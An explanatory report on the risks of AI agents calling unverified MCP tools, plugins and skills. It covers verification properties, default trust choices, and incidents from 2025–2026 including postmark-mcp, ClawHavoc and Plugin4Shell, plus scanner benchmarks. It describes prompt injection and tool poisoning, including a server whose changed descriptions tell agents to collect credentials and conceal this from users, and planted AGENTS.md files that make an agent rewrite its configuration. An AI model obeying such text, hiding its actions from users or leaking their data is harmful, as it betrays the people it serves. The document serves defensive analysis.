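# How AI agents should treat tools and services they cannot verify

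## What does an AI agent rely on when it calls a tool?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses what to do next and other programs do it. The model can only produce text. To read a file, search the web or send a message, it needs a tool, which is a function that the model names in its output and another program runs. The host, such as Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, is the application that runs the model, forwards its tool calls and holds the user's permissions. Some tools come with the host, but many come from servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to any host that connects. A server may run on the user's own computer or on somebody else's.

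Hosts and servers commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the de facto standard for this. Anyone can write and publish a server. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, reports tens of thousands of MCP servers in public registries and notes that independent authors, some of them possibly untrustworthy, now write and distribute the tools that agents use. Users also install plugins or skills, which are packages of instructions, code or tool connections. An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent.

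In all these cases, the agent acts through software whose operator, code and behavior it often cannot verify. It can refuse to use the software, use it, or use it with limited authority. The sensible choice depends on what the call exposes.

### One call, from request to result

Suppose a freelance designer tells an agent to email the March invoice to a client. The invoice is a file on the designer's computer. The mail tool comes from a remote MCP server that the designer connected a month ago.

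The host first sends the server a `tools/list` message to request its available tools. Each entry in the reply has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's inputs. One entry might be `send_email`, with fields for the recipient, subject, body and attachment. The host copies these entries into the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output, including the user's request and the earlier conversation.

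The model then picks a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without the user naming one. The model outputs a proposed call, which contains the name `send_email` and a value, called an argument, for each field. The tool has not run yet. The host can forward the proposal, drop it, or show it to the designer first. If the host forwards it, a `tools/call` message goes to the server. Since the July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on its blog, every such request is self-contained, with no opening handshake or continuing session.

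The server then runs its code. It may first request more information from the user through the host, which is called elicitation in MCP. It logs in to the designer's mail provider, sends the message and returns a short result, such as "Message sent". The host adds this result to the model's context, and the model tells the designer that the invoice has been sent, although its only evidence is the line of text from the server.

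If the agent had given the job to a subagent, the subagent would have had the same exchange and reported back to the agent, also as text.

### What crosses the boundary

Descriptions and results come in, and arguments and credentials go out.

The model reads incoming text in the same context as the user's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text written to make the model follow someone other than its user. It can arrive in an email, a web page or a tool's result, and is usually called tool poisoning when it is in a tool's own description. In the invoice case, the result might also include a request to forward some other messages, and the result format has no reliable way to mark that request as text to read and not obey. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) adds that hosts by default admit a server's response into the context as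 trusted input. A description can also mislead without giving any orders. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

The outgoing arguments in this example include the client's name, the sum owed and, inside the attachment, the designer's bank details. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets the aim of keeping the full conversation with the host and sending servers only the context they need. Meeting that aim depends on the host and the model. Whatever the model writes into an argument reaches the server, and if a schema has a field for "background", the model may well fill it with parts of the conversation.

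The credential is often a bearer token, a string that lets whoever holds it act on an account. Its permissions, or scopes, determine what the holder can do. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against giving a server a token with broad scopes before any task needs them. A token for the designer's whole mailbox would let the mail server read old messages as well as send new ones.

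A local server adds another risk because its code runs on the user's machine. The same guidance describes local servers as downloaded programs that run with the host application's privileges, and it warns that users cannot see the commands being executed. Unless something restricts it, such a server can open the invoice and the files next to it without the model passing them to it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a paper on what signatures guarantee for MCP tools, adds that the host usually starts a local server once and keeps it running for the whole session, so one process receives the inputs of every call to that server.

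A remote server has no such access to the disk, but any data sent to it leaves the machine. The NSA prefers a local server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. It also tells organisations that audit code to apply their strictest review to MCP servers. Without that review, it is hard to use a local server safely.

### Four things one might want to verify

People who ask whether a tool is "verified" may mean any of four properties, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

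Identity means who runs the tool. When a host connects to a remote server over an encrypted web connection, the TLS protocol confirms that it has reached the address it asked for. OAuth, a common standard for granting access, establishes what the user may do on that server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposal for an added check on servers, notes that neither settles whether the host should accept the server as a provider of tools, since an attacker's own domain can have a valid certificate. Names are even weaker evidence, and the MCP specification warns hosts not to rely on them to tell servers apart, because two servers may use the same one. The designer's host can therefore observe an address and a certificate, but it relies on a registry, a link or the designer to connect that address to the mail company the designer has in mind.

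Integrity means that the tool is still the version that someone reviewed. A host can check this fairly well for a local package by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the package changes, and comparing it with the hash of the reviewed version. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, records that MCP has no built-in mechanism for this check, so the host maker has to build it. A matching hash also misses any code that the server downloads after it starts. For a remote server, the host can do little more than compare the current description with an earlier one. The operator can replace the code without changing the description, and the host would receive exactly the same list of tools.

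Behaviour covers whether the tool returns accurate results and has no hidden effects. The host sees the server's structured response but, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues put it, not the server's internal memory or execution logic. It can check the response's form, but "Message sent" has the right form even if no message went out or a copy went somewhere else. Some false results are discovered in other ways, for instance when the client writes to ask where the invoice is, but the designer would see no sign of a copy that the server sent from its own machine. Signatures do not solve this problem. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, a signature proves where a release came from, but it covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the code.

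Data handling covers how long the operator keeps the invoice afterwards, whether it reuses the contents for another purpose, and to whom it passes them on. With a remote server, the caller usually cannot observe any of this. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* notes that MCP has no field in which a server could declare how sensitive the data it may handle is, so the protocol has no place to record even a promise about data handling. The designer must rely on a privacy policy, perhaps a contract, and the law. A local server with no network connection and no lasting storage is a much easier case, because the designer can rely on those limits instead of the operator's word.

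A tool is unverified if any of these is missing. The term describes what the caller knows, so an unverified tool may be harmless. "Untrusted" means that the host will not rely on the tool's output or behavior. A host can also treat a verified tool as untrusted, and the NSA recommends treating outputs as untrusted input to the next step even when they come from vetted components. "Malicious" describes the tool or the people who control it, whatever the host believes, so a trusted tool can be malicious. Rostamzadeh and colleagues model a server that at first returns the same correct results as an honest server, then falsifies its results after a set number of calls. The host often cannot tell a harmless unverified tool from a malicious one when it has to decide, so it needs a rule with acceptable results in both cases.

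### Refusing, proceeding and what lies between

Suppose the designer's host normally compares the mail tool with a list of reviewed versions, and today the list does not load. The loading failure is no evidence either way about whether somebody has changed the tool, whereas a mismatch would be evidence that somebody had.

A host that fails open proceeds when it cannot make a check, so here it sends the invoice anyway. Most likely the client receives it and the designer never hears about the problem. But if the tool has changed for the worse, a stranger may have the bank details, or the client may have received an invoice with a different account number.

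A host that fails closed does not make the call and reports the reason to the designer. No data reaches the tool through this call, but the invoice goes out late or the designer sends it by hand. The tool may well have been harmless, in which case the delay prevented no harm.

Intermediate permission is any design that lets the call go ahead under a limit. The host might show the designer the recipient, text and attachment and wait for approval. It might run a local mail tool in a sandbox, a closed environment where the invoice is the only file the program can access. Or it might replace the token for the whole mailbox with one that permits only one message to one address.

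Each of these limits addresses a different risk. Approval lets the designer catch a wrong recipient, but the screen shows only the arguments, not what the server does with them. A sandbox on the designer's machine doesn't affect what a remote operator records. The narrow token stops the server from using that token to read old mail, but the server still receives this invoice. The most direct way to limit data-handling risk is to send the server less data.

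The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that agents stop by default and escalate to human reviewers when a situation is uncertain. This is a form of failing closed in which a person can still allow the call.

### Who sets the default

A remote call goes through only if the model proposes it, the host forwards it and the network carries it, so any one of the three can block it. But once a local server is running, its code can act without a call from the model, and then only the restrictions on its process limit what it can do.

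The model's developer uses training to influence how readily the model proposes a call to an unfamiliar tool or asks the user first. This tendency isn't guaranteed to hold, and it is the part of the system that prompt injection targets. The host's maker has more control because the host can block any call the model proposes. MCP's architecture makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements.

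An organisation can restrict its agents to approved tools and versions, or route their traffic through a proxy that only reaches listed addresses. The user decides which servers to connect and answers any prompts the host displays.

The server's author can also influence how a host treats a tool, even though the author is the party whose trustworthiness is in question. MCP lets a server attach annotations to its tools, such as a statement that a tool only reads data. According to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), a host might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask for confirmation before a destructive one. Under the specification, hosts are to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, so the author's influence depends on whether the host already trusts the server.

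The protocol itself gives an agent little to rely on. The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and the specification gives such words formal force only when they are capitalised. The detailed rules for tools state that a human "SHOULD" be able to deny calls, which makes this a recommendation. The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level.

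When nobody deliberately chooses whether to rely on a tool, the agent usually proceeds. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, the typical host shows the model every tool that a connected server lists, so accepting a server once means accepting all its tools, including those it adds later. The NSA likewise finds that a connected server can often gain new functions or access to more data without fresh approval. On many hosts, the approval that the designer gave a mail server a month ago would cover whatever the server offers today.

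## What has gone wrong with tools that nobody had verified?

Most public knowledge of harmful agent tools comes from security companies, many of which sell products to detect them. Their descriptions of the code are fairly reliable, since other people could usually download and inspect it. Their figures for scale are less reliable because they tend to count packages or downloads, and hardly anyone has counted victims.

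### Changes after approval (July to September 2025)

Researchers at the security company Check Point found that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, let a user's approval of an MCP server cover later changes to it. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve a server the first time it appeared in this file. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor attached the approval to the server's name and never checked whether the command had changed. After the approval, someone with write access to a shared project could therefore replace a harmless command with a hostile one, and it would run on a colleague's machine every time the colleague opened the project.

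This was a demonstration, and the researchers report no victims. A user could have noticed the change by reading the file's history, but Cursor didn't prompt anyone to look. GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the public vulnerability record, lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected. Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025, and they released a fix on 29 July. According to Charikov and colleagues, any edit to a configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so users had no special reason to update quickly.

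Two months later, a change of this kind reached real users. Postmark, an email delivery service, maintains an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send mail. A developer with no connection to the company copied it and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The early versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi, the security company that discovered this, points out that the AI assistant would have seen only a working email tool.

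Users had one good way to find out that the package was not Postmark's, which was to search the company's own documentation. Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, so the search would not have led to this package. Other signs were reassuring. The developer used his real name and had ordinary projects on GitHub, and a user who read the code of an early version would have found nothing wrong with it. Koi's automated scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behavior had changed. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, eight days after the bad version came out. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, followed a day later.

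Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gives about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure is a measurement, and Koi itself calls the result a "guestimate". *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), puts total downloads at a little over 1,643, or roughly one week at Koi's rate. Koi also writes that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But ThaiCERT dates the first upload of this one to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so nobody had relied on it for more than two days by then.

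The theft was possible because the default was to accept whatever version the registry currently offered under a familiar name. Pinning, which means fixing a tool to one reviewed version, would have protected anyone who had reviewed an earlier release from the extra line. It would not have helped a user who first installed the package on 18 September and didn't read the code.

### Malicious from the start (February to June 2026)

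OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is a marketplace where they find skills for it. In early February 2026 Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent helped with the analysis and a human researcher validated each finding. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign it called ClawHavoc.

The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation that presented malware as a prerequisite. On a Mac, the malware stole saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. About a third of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Others posed as video summarisers or automatic updaters, and 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line program.

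A careful user might have wondered why a video summariser needed a separate program from a stranger's web page. Reading the skill's code would have helped less, because the malware was somewhere else. But two of the six malicious skills outside the campaign contained the harmful line themselves, deep inside code that otherwise worked as described.

By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills in a marketplace of more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from about 12% to about 8%. Other counts differ. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that researchers had tied 1,184 packages to 12 accounts by 5 February. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, cites an estimate by Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analyzed. These figures all come from vendors, cover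 different dates and samples, and don't measure how many people lost anything. A host that refused every ClawHub skill would have avoided the campaign, but most of the skills it refused would probably have been harmless.

Two defaults helped the attackers. ClawHub let any GitHub account more than a week old publish skills, according to VPNCentral. OpenClaw put no barrier between a skill and the agent that used it. Unit 42 says that a malicious skill, once installed, therefore had complete control over the agent's identity, including any accounts where the agent was already logged in.

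The next attack would have fooled some people who check a tool before installing it. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), published on 5 February, describes an attack by SmartLoader, a criminal operation that had previously hidden malware in pirated software. An independent developer had written an MCP server that lets an assistant read sleep and recovery data from the Oura Ring, a wearable health sensor. According to Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, SmartLoader first put up a clean copy of this server and used at least five fake GitHub accounts to make the project look popular. About a month later, it published a version with malware under another account and got that version listed in MCP Market, a public registry. The malware collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys.

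The copy's displayed source code matched the original, but the download contained an extra, unreadable file, and the list of contributors omitted the original author. Few users would have known to check for either sign. Straiker inferred that the accounts were fake because they were created recently and behaved similarly, which is suggestive but does not establish who ran each one. Straiker says the campaign exposed thousands of developers, but does not give a count of actual victims. The registry listed submissions by default, and users who took a listing as a sign of review were relying on a check that had not caught the malware.

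Reports of "lookalike" MCP servers in late April were probably about the SmartLoader attack, not a new one. UpGuard (2026), another security company, uses the SmartLoader case as its main example. The OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes*, a machine-written database entry, describes the same pattern of copied servers and stolen credentials over four months. It classes this as a hazard, meaning plausible future harm, although Straiker had described a live campaign.

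UpGuard added evidence of how easily such mistakes happen. It found mistyped and near-identical server names in a set of 18,000 configuration files that developers had left public on GitHub. It also counted between 3 and 15 lookalikes per brand on MCP.so, a registry of more than 16,500 servers. These figures again come from a vendor, and a lookalike is not necessarily malicious, since an independent developer may have written a connector for a well-known product and named it after the product.

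Two npm packages from June 2026 are clearer cases. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) and *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describe packages that took the names of the official MCP servers for GitHub and Postgres, without the prefix that identifies the official publisher. Anyone who forgot the prefix installed the wrong package, which sent their machine's name to an outside address during installation. The address in the GitHub case included the word "canary", a common term for a harmless test signal, so this may have been an experiment in counting such errors, though the users had not agreed to take part.

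### A server that waited (August 2026)

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a malicious server that would have passed a short test before being accepted. The server, named `productivity-suite`, formatted and summarised text as advertised. After a client had made three tool calls, it began to return different tool descriptions, which contained instructions for the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials and to conceal this from the user. Rostamzadeh and colleagues had modelled such a delayed switch in a server's results, but here the tool descriptions changed, which makes this a case of tool poisoning.

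Fogel works at Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Pillar attributes the campaign to one GitHub account, which opened 23 pull requests in 74 minutes on 10 August to try to get the server into other people's projects. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. When Fogel reviewed the 23 requests, maintainers had merged none through GitHub; 19 were closed and four were still open. He reports no victims. The attempt was real, but on this evidence it failed when people had to accept the changes.

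The server's source code was public, so anyone who read it could have found the three-call trigger. Pillar confirmed with harmless requests that the running server behaved the way the code specified. Users normally cannot count on a remote server matching its published code.

If a project had accepted the change, the danger would have come from hosts that accept new tool descriptions by default without asking for approval again. Fogel recommends that hosts store a fingerprint of each description when it is approved and ask for approval again if the description changes. This would have worked here because the attack had to reach the model as text. It would have missed `postmark-mcp`, where Koi found that the hidden copy was the only change. A hash of the whole package would have caught that change.

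### Instructions that nobody installed (September and October 2026)

In the earlier cases somebody chose the tool, or was supposed to, but coding agents can also pick up software by following text they find while working. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a test in which researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains of defence contractors and large companies for `llms.txt` files, which websites publish for language models to read. On 120 sites, the files pointed to code packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and uploaded test packages that would contact their server when a machine ran them. They received the first contact within an hour.

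Researchers ran this as a test, although it reached a machine outside their laboratory. Looking up the package name would have shown that the package was newly registered, but a well-known company had recommended it on its own website without owning the name.

In October, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a related problem on a customer's machine. Many coding agents read a file called `AGENTS.md` when they start work in a folder and treat its contents as instructions. Normally the user or a colleague wrote the file, but nobody knows how this one got into the customer's Downloads folder. It looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it led the agent to try to install an npm package that researchers had already identified as malicious. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran.

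Forever then showed in its laboratory how the attack might have begun. A web page saved such a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user, and an agent that later started in that folder obeyed it. The planted instructions made the agent rewrite its own configuration, after which it could run an attacker's code or hand over its login token. OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's real package inside an isolated virtual machine, and Forever also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. The file and the blocked installation are evidence of a real attack, but the silent download only shows one way the attack could have begun.

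The scale is unclear. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. One figure is also ambiguous. Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but in its summary for managers it makes the much weaker claim that half the companies it measured had employees running these assistants at all.

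The user could have opened the file, which was plain text, or started the agent in another folder, but someone who did not know the file existed would be unlikely to think of either. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows `AGENTS.md` is working as designed, but the design itself seems flawed. Forever notes that operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet. A host could do the same before it follows an instruction file it has not seen before.

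### Harm before the first call (November 2026)

The most recent attack worked without deceptive instructions or a mistake by the model. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarises a report of 26 November by the security company Apiiro. Two MCP servers on GitHub promised to let an assistant check the user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. As soon as the host launched either server, the server downloaded a program that steals data and another that hijacks the clipboard. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) likewise reports that the malware, which affected Windows machines, started before the agent's first tool call.

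A prompt before each tool call would not have stopped this, because the malware ran without one. The code that started the download was in the server's public files, so a user who could read Python had some chance of noticing it. Everyone else had only a plausible description and installation instructions to go on. The problem was the default of starting a local server with all of the user's privileges.

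Apiiro counted 36 live repositories in the operation. It also found that the clipboard program's 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February. This is the best available figure for money lost through any of these attacks, but it too comes from a vendor. Some of the payments may also have come from people who got the same malware elsewhere.

### Inherited authority and trust given once

The attackers' code or instructions used permissions that users had already granted, often unknowingly, so none of the attackers had to break into an account to get started. The Oura clone was supposed to read sleep data, but it could also read browser passwords because it ran as an ordinary program under the user's account. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program has a permission because of who runs it, whether or not its task requires it.

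Removing unneeded permissions would have stopped only some of these attacks. A sleep tracker doesn't need browser passwords, so a sandbox could have hidden them without any loss to the user. `postmark-mcp` would have been harder to stop because it misused the one permission it needed, which was to send email. Only a limit on the recipients could have blocked the extra copy.

The victims, or the software acting for them, also tended to decide only once what to trust. Cursor remembered a server's name, and the coding agent in the Downloads case trusted a folder. With Cursor, `postmark-mcp` and `productivity-suite`, the danger arrived after a user would normally have decided, so a second check at the right moment could have caught it. The ClawHavoc skills and the fake exchange servers were hostile from the first day, and a user who accepted one had already lost a good deal before anyone could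 check again.

A later check still has some value in those cases, because malware keeps stealing until someone removes it. The developer of `postmark-mcp` deleted it from npm after Koi contacted him, but Koi points out that this did not affect the copies people had already installed. From 26 September 2025, a host could have found the package in a public list of malicious software, but one that had checked only at installation would have kept sending him the mail.

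## How much can be checked before a tool is used?

Before an agent first calls a tool, its host can look up who owns the tool's name, rely on a marketplace's review, check a signature, pin a version, run a scanner or demand a signed clearance from the server. Most of these checks concern identity or integrity. Review and scanning also examine behavior, but they make many errors. None of the checks shows what an operator does with the data it receives.

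| Check | Identity | Integrity | Behavior | Data handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry name ownership | Who controls an account or domain | No | No | No |
| Marketplace review | Sometimes | Only for the version reviewed | Partly, if someone reads or tests the code | Rarely |
| Code signing | Who holds the signing key | Yes, for the signed files | No | No |
| Pinning | No | Yes, for local files | No | No |
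| Automated scanning | No | No | Partly, with errors | Only what the code reveals |
| Signed admission of servers | Who received clearance, and from whom | No | No, but it limits which tools can run | A signer's judgment, without proof |

### Names and listings

The official MCP Registry, which the protocol's maintainers run, mainly checks names. Publishers have to log in to a GitHub account to use a name based on it, or prove that they control a web domain to use a name based on that domain. The registry also checks that a listed package declares the same server name, which makes it harder for publishers to list someone else's package as their own. It stores a description of each server and a pointer to the code or service, but not the code itself. It leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its entries.

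An entry is therefore decent evidence that whoever controls a certain account or domain published it. A name based on the mail company's own domain would largely settle the designer's question about identity, if the designer knows the right domain and reads the whole name. But a stranger could still list a mail server under their own GitHub account, and the entry could be completely accurate even if the program stole mail.

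Other registries often check less. OX Security, a company that sells software security products, tried to place a poisoned entry in eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it. The test did not measure how long the entry would have stayed listed or how many people would have installed it. But users cannot assume that somebody has reviewed a tool just because a registry lists it.

Skill marketplaces also differ in how much they check. Yang, Ying and colleagues found in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) that ClawHub and skills.sh each run three scanners on submitted skills, while SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, runs none.

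Other users don't do much reviewing either. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026, almost twice as many as 91 days earlier. About 78% had no stars and no comments, and even a star doesn't show that someone reviewed the skill. Among the skills with readable text, 85% mentioned privileged actions, such as running commands or using credentials. The 85% figure comes mostly from matching text patterns, so it doesn't mean that the skills were harmful.

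Someone else can also gain control of a name after a user has checked it. The security company AIR studied skills whose code repositories an outsider could take over. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 post about a later finding, reports that the study found 925 such skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. These are a vendor's figures, and an affected agent was not necessarily harmed. After a takeover, the skill keeps the same name and location, so a user who had already checked them would have no reason to look again.

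### Signatures and pins

A publisher signs a release with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files have not changed since. This is useful only if the host knows whose key it is. Otherwise, a valid signature just shows that someone signed the files. Code signed with a known key can still contain a hidden routine.

Pinning requires only the hash of a reviewed version, not a key. Red Hat (2026) warns that without a pin or a hash, a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the default branch of its repository at that moment. A single malicious change would reach everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

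A pin also keeps out security fixes until somebody reviews the new version, so the reviewing has to continue for as long as the tool is in use. It also preserves anything harmful that the original review missed. Pinning one of the ClawHavoc skills, for example, would have kept its malicious instructions in place.

### Pins that four agents did not check

AIR's September post showed that even a carefully reviewed pin could fail. The flaw, which AIR named Plugin4Shell, affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces for these agents can pin a plugin to a commit, an exact snapshot of its code identified by a 40-character hash. The agents requested the pinned commit from Git, the program that manages the snapshots, but did not check that they had received it. Git can interpret such a request in more than one way, so someone who controlled the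 plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless installed plugin without the user doing anything. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line of code. After fetching the files, the agent compares them with the pinned version and stops if they don't match.

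AIR found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. They responded quite differently:

- Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, which came out on 16 June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) checked the release notes and found no mention of the fix.
- OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, and its public list of changes mentions the new check.
- Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. Digital Matters looked for one on 27 September and found none. GitHub's documentation meanwhile described pinned plugins as immune to later changes in a repository's branches.
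- Google said in August that it would not repair Gemini CLI, because it was retiring the program.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says in its post that customers using them were not affected. Several news outlets covered the flaw, including The Information, but Constantin and Trent mostly repeat AIR's account. The best outside support is OpenAI's list of changes, which describes a check that Codex would not have needed if it had already been verifying its pins. So the flaw seems well established, at least for Codex.

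AIR's claim that the flaw left "millions of agents" vulnerable is weaker. AIR does not say how many plugins were exposed, and an attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin in use, for example through a stolen account. AIR also acknowledges that a marketplace could block the main version of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which does not allow the misleading names the attack requires. This would not have protected Gemini CLI, which had a different version of the flaw.

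### Signed admission of servers

The checks described so far apply mainly to files. *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, which Alfredo Metere first released in May 2026, proposes a system for checking the server a host is about to contact. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes software that includes this system. If the designer's host used it, it would work as follows.

The mail server's operator publishes a clearance, a short signed document at a fixed address on the server's own site. It names the server, its publisher, and the most sensitive level of data the server may handle, such as "internal" or "confidential". The signature covers the level, so raising the level later would invalidate the signature.

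The host then checks its trust root, a list of the public keys it accepts and the levels each key may approve. In the strict version, the host locks this list when it starts, so a prompt injection cannot add a new signer later. The host refuses the server if the signature is wrong, or if the signer is not on the list, has expired or may not approve the stated level. It also refuses if the level is too low for the data, so a server cleared only for "internal" data could not receive an invoice that the designer's organisation had classed as "confidential". A clearance can also list the addresses where it is valid, which stops a different server from presenting a copy.

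Even on an approved server, the agent can use only the tools on the host's closed list for that server. The list might include `send_email` but no tool that deletes messages. If the model calls a tool that isn't on the list, the host blocks the call before any data leaves the machine, even if the server advertises that tool. This reverses the usual default of accepting all of a server's tools at once.

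Finally, the host records each decision in an audit log. A hash links each entry to the previous one, so an auditor can detect if somebody has removed or altered an entry.

If a server has no valid clearance, the strict version refuses it. The open version issues a warning and lets the host proceed if it explicitly opts in. The difference matters a lot now because, as Metere acknowledges, public third-party servers don't publish these clearances. Even his main example, Google's Gmail server, has none. Enclawed admits that server through a connector Enclawed has signed, and skips the clearance check. The protection here comes from Enclawed's decision to accept Google and from the closed tool list. A host maker could adopt both without any new standard.

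Metere had a language model generate 14,378 forged clearances and 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list. The host refused them all. But it accepts only exact names and valid signatures, and the model did not have a signing key, so this is more a check for programming errors than a measure of how safe the system makes an agent. Such testing still has some value, since Metere reports that his adversarial tests exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a clearance to a server's address.

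The system proves who received clearance and who granted it, but not that the server is honest. Metere says it does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. If the designer's host permits `send_email`, a server that secretly copies every message, as `postmark-mcp` did, would pass every check. The clearance level records a signer's opinion about what data the server should receive, and the server's operator could still keep the invoice or sell its contents. The system also has no way yet to revoke an individual clearance, a feature Metere lists as future work.

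### What scanners catch and what they flag by mistake

Scanners are the main way to examine the behavior of thousands of tools. Some match code and text against fixed rules, and others ask a language model to judge each tool. A good scanner would catch nearly all malicious tools and rarely flag harmless ones.

Four papers from 2026 measured both rates for skills. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on skills from seven datasets. *MalSkillBench* (2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used only 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) ran its comparison on skills from sources kept separate from its training data.

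| Scanner and setting | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, with the model Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | Yang and colleagues |
| Cisco, with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | Yang and colleagues |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | *MalSkillBench* |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | *MalSkillBench* |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | *MalSkillBench* |
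| Cisco, by number of alerts | 91% | 55% | *The Devil Wears Markdown* |
| Cisco, with the small model Qwen3:8B | 85% | 67% | *The Devil Wears Markdown* |
| Cisco, local behavioral mode | 2.5% | 1.1% | *MaliciousSkillBench* |
| SkillFortify, offline | 25.3% | 49.9% | *MaliciousSkillBench* |
| SkillSpector, fixed rules only | 0% | 0.6% | *MaliciousSkillBench* |

Cisco's scanner caught 95% of malicious skills in one test and 2.5% in another. The tests differed in the scanner's mode, the skills scanned, and which results counted as a flag. So knowing which scanner a marketplace uses means little without knowing the settings. The choice of model also matters. On one set of real malicious skills, Yang and colleagues found that Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

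The scanner skill-vetter had the best balance between catching malicious skills and passing harmless ones. It is a set of instructions for a coding agent, and Yang and colleagues found no marketplace that uses it. Most of the other scanners either missed many malicious skills or flagged many harmless ones, and SkillFortify did both.

*MalSkillBench* attributes many of the misses to the way attackers write skills. They often present the harmful step as a plausible prerequisite or an ordinary-looking instruction, which contains nothing that a simple rule would match. Yang and colleagues found that some scanners detected the malicious part but rated it too minor to block, or dismissed it in a later review. False alarms often came from treating any use of credentials as suspicious, even when the skill needed them for its stated purpose. Some of these problems can be fixed, since the researchers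 improved skill-vetter's average score in eight of nine settings by rewording its instructions.

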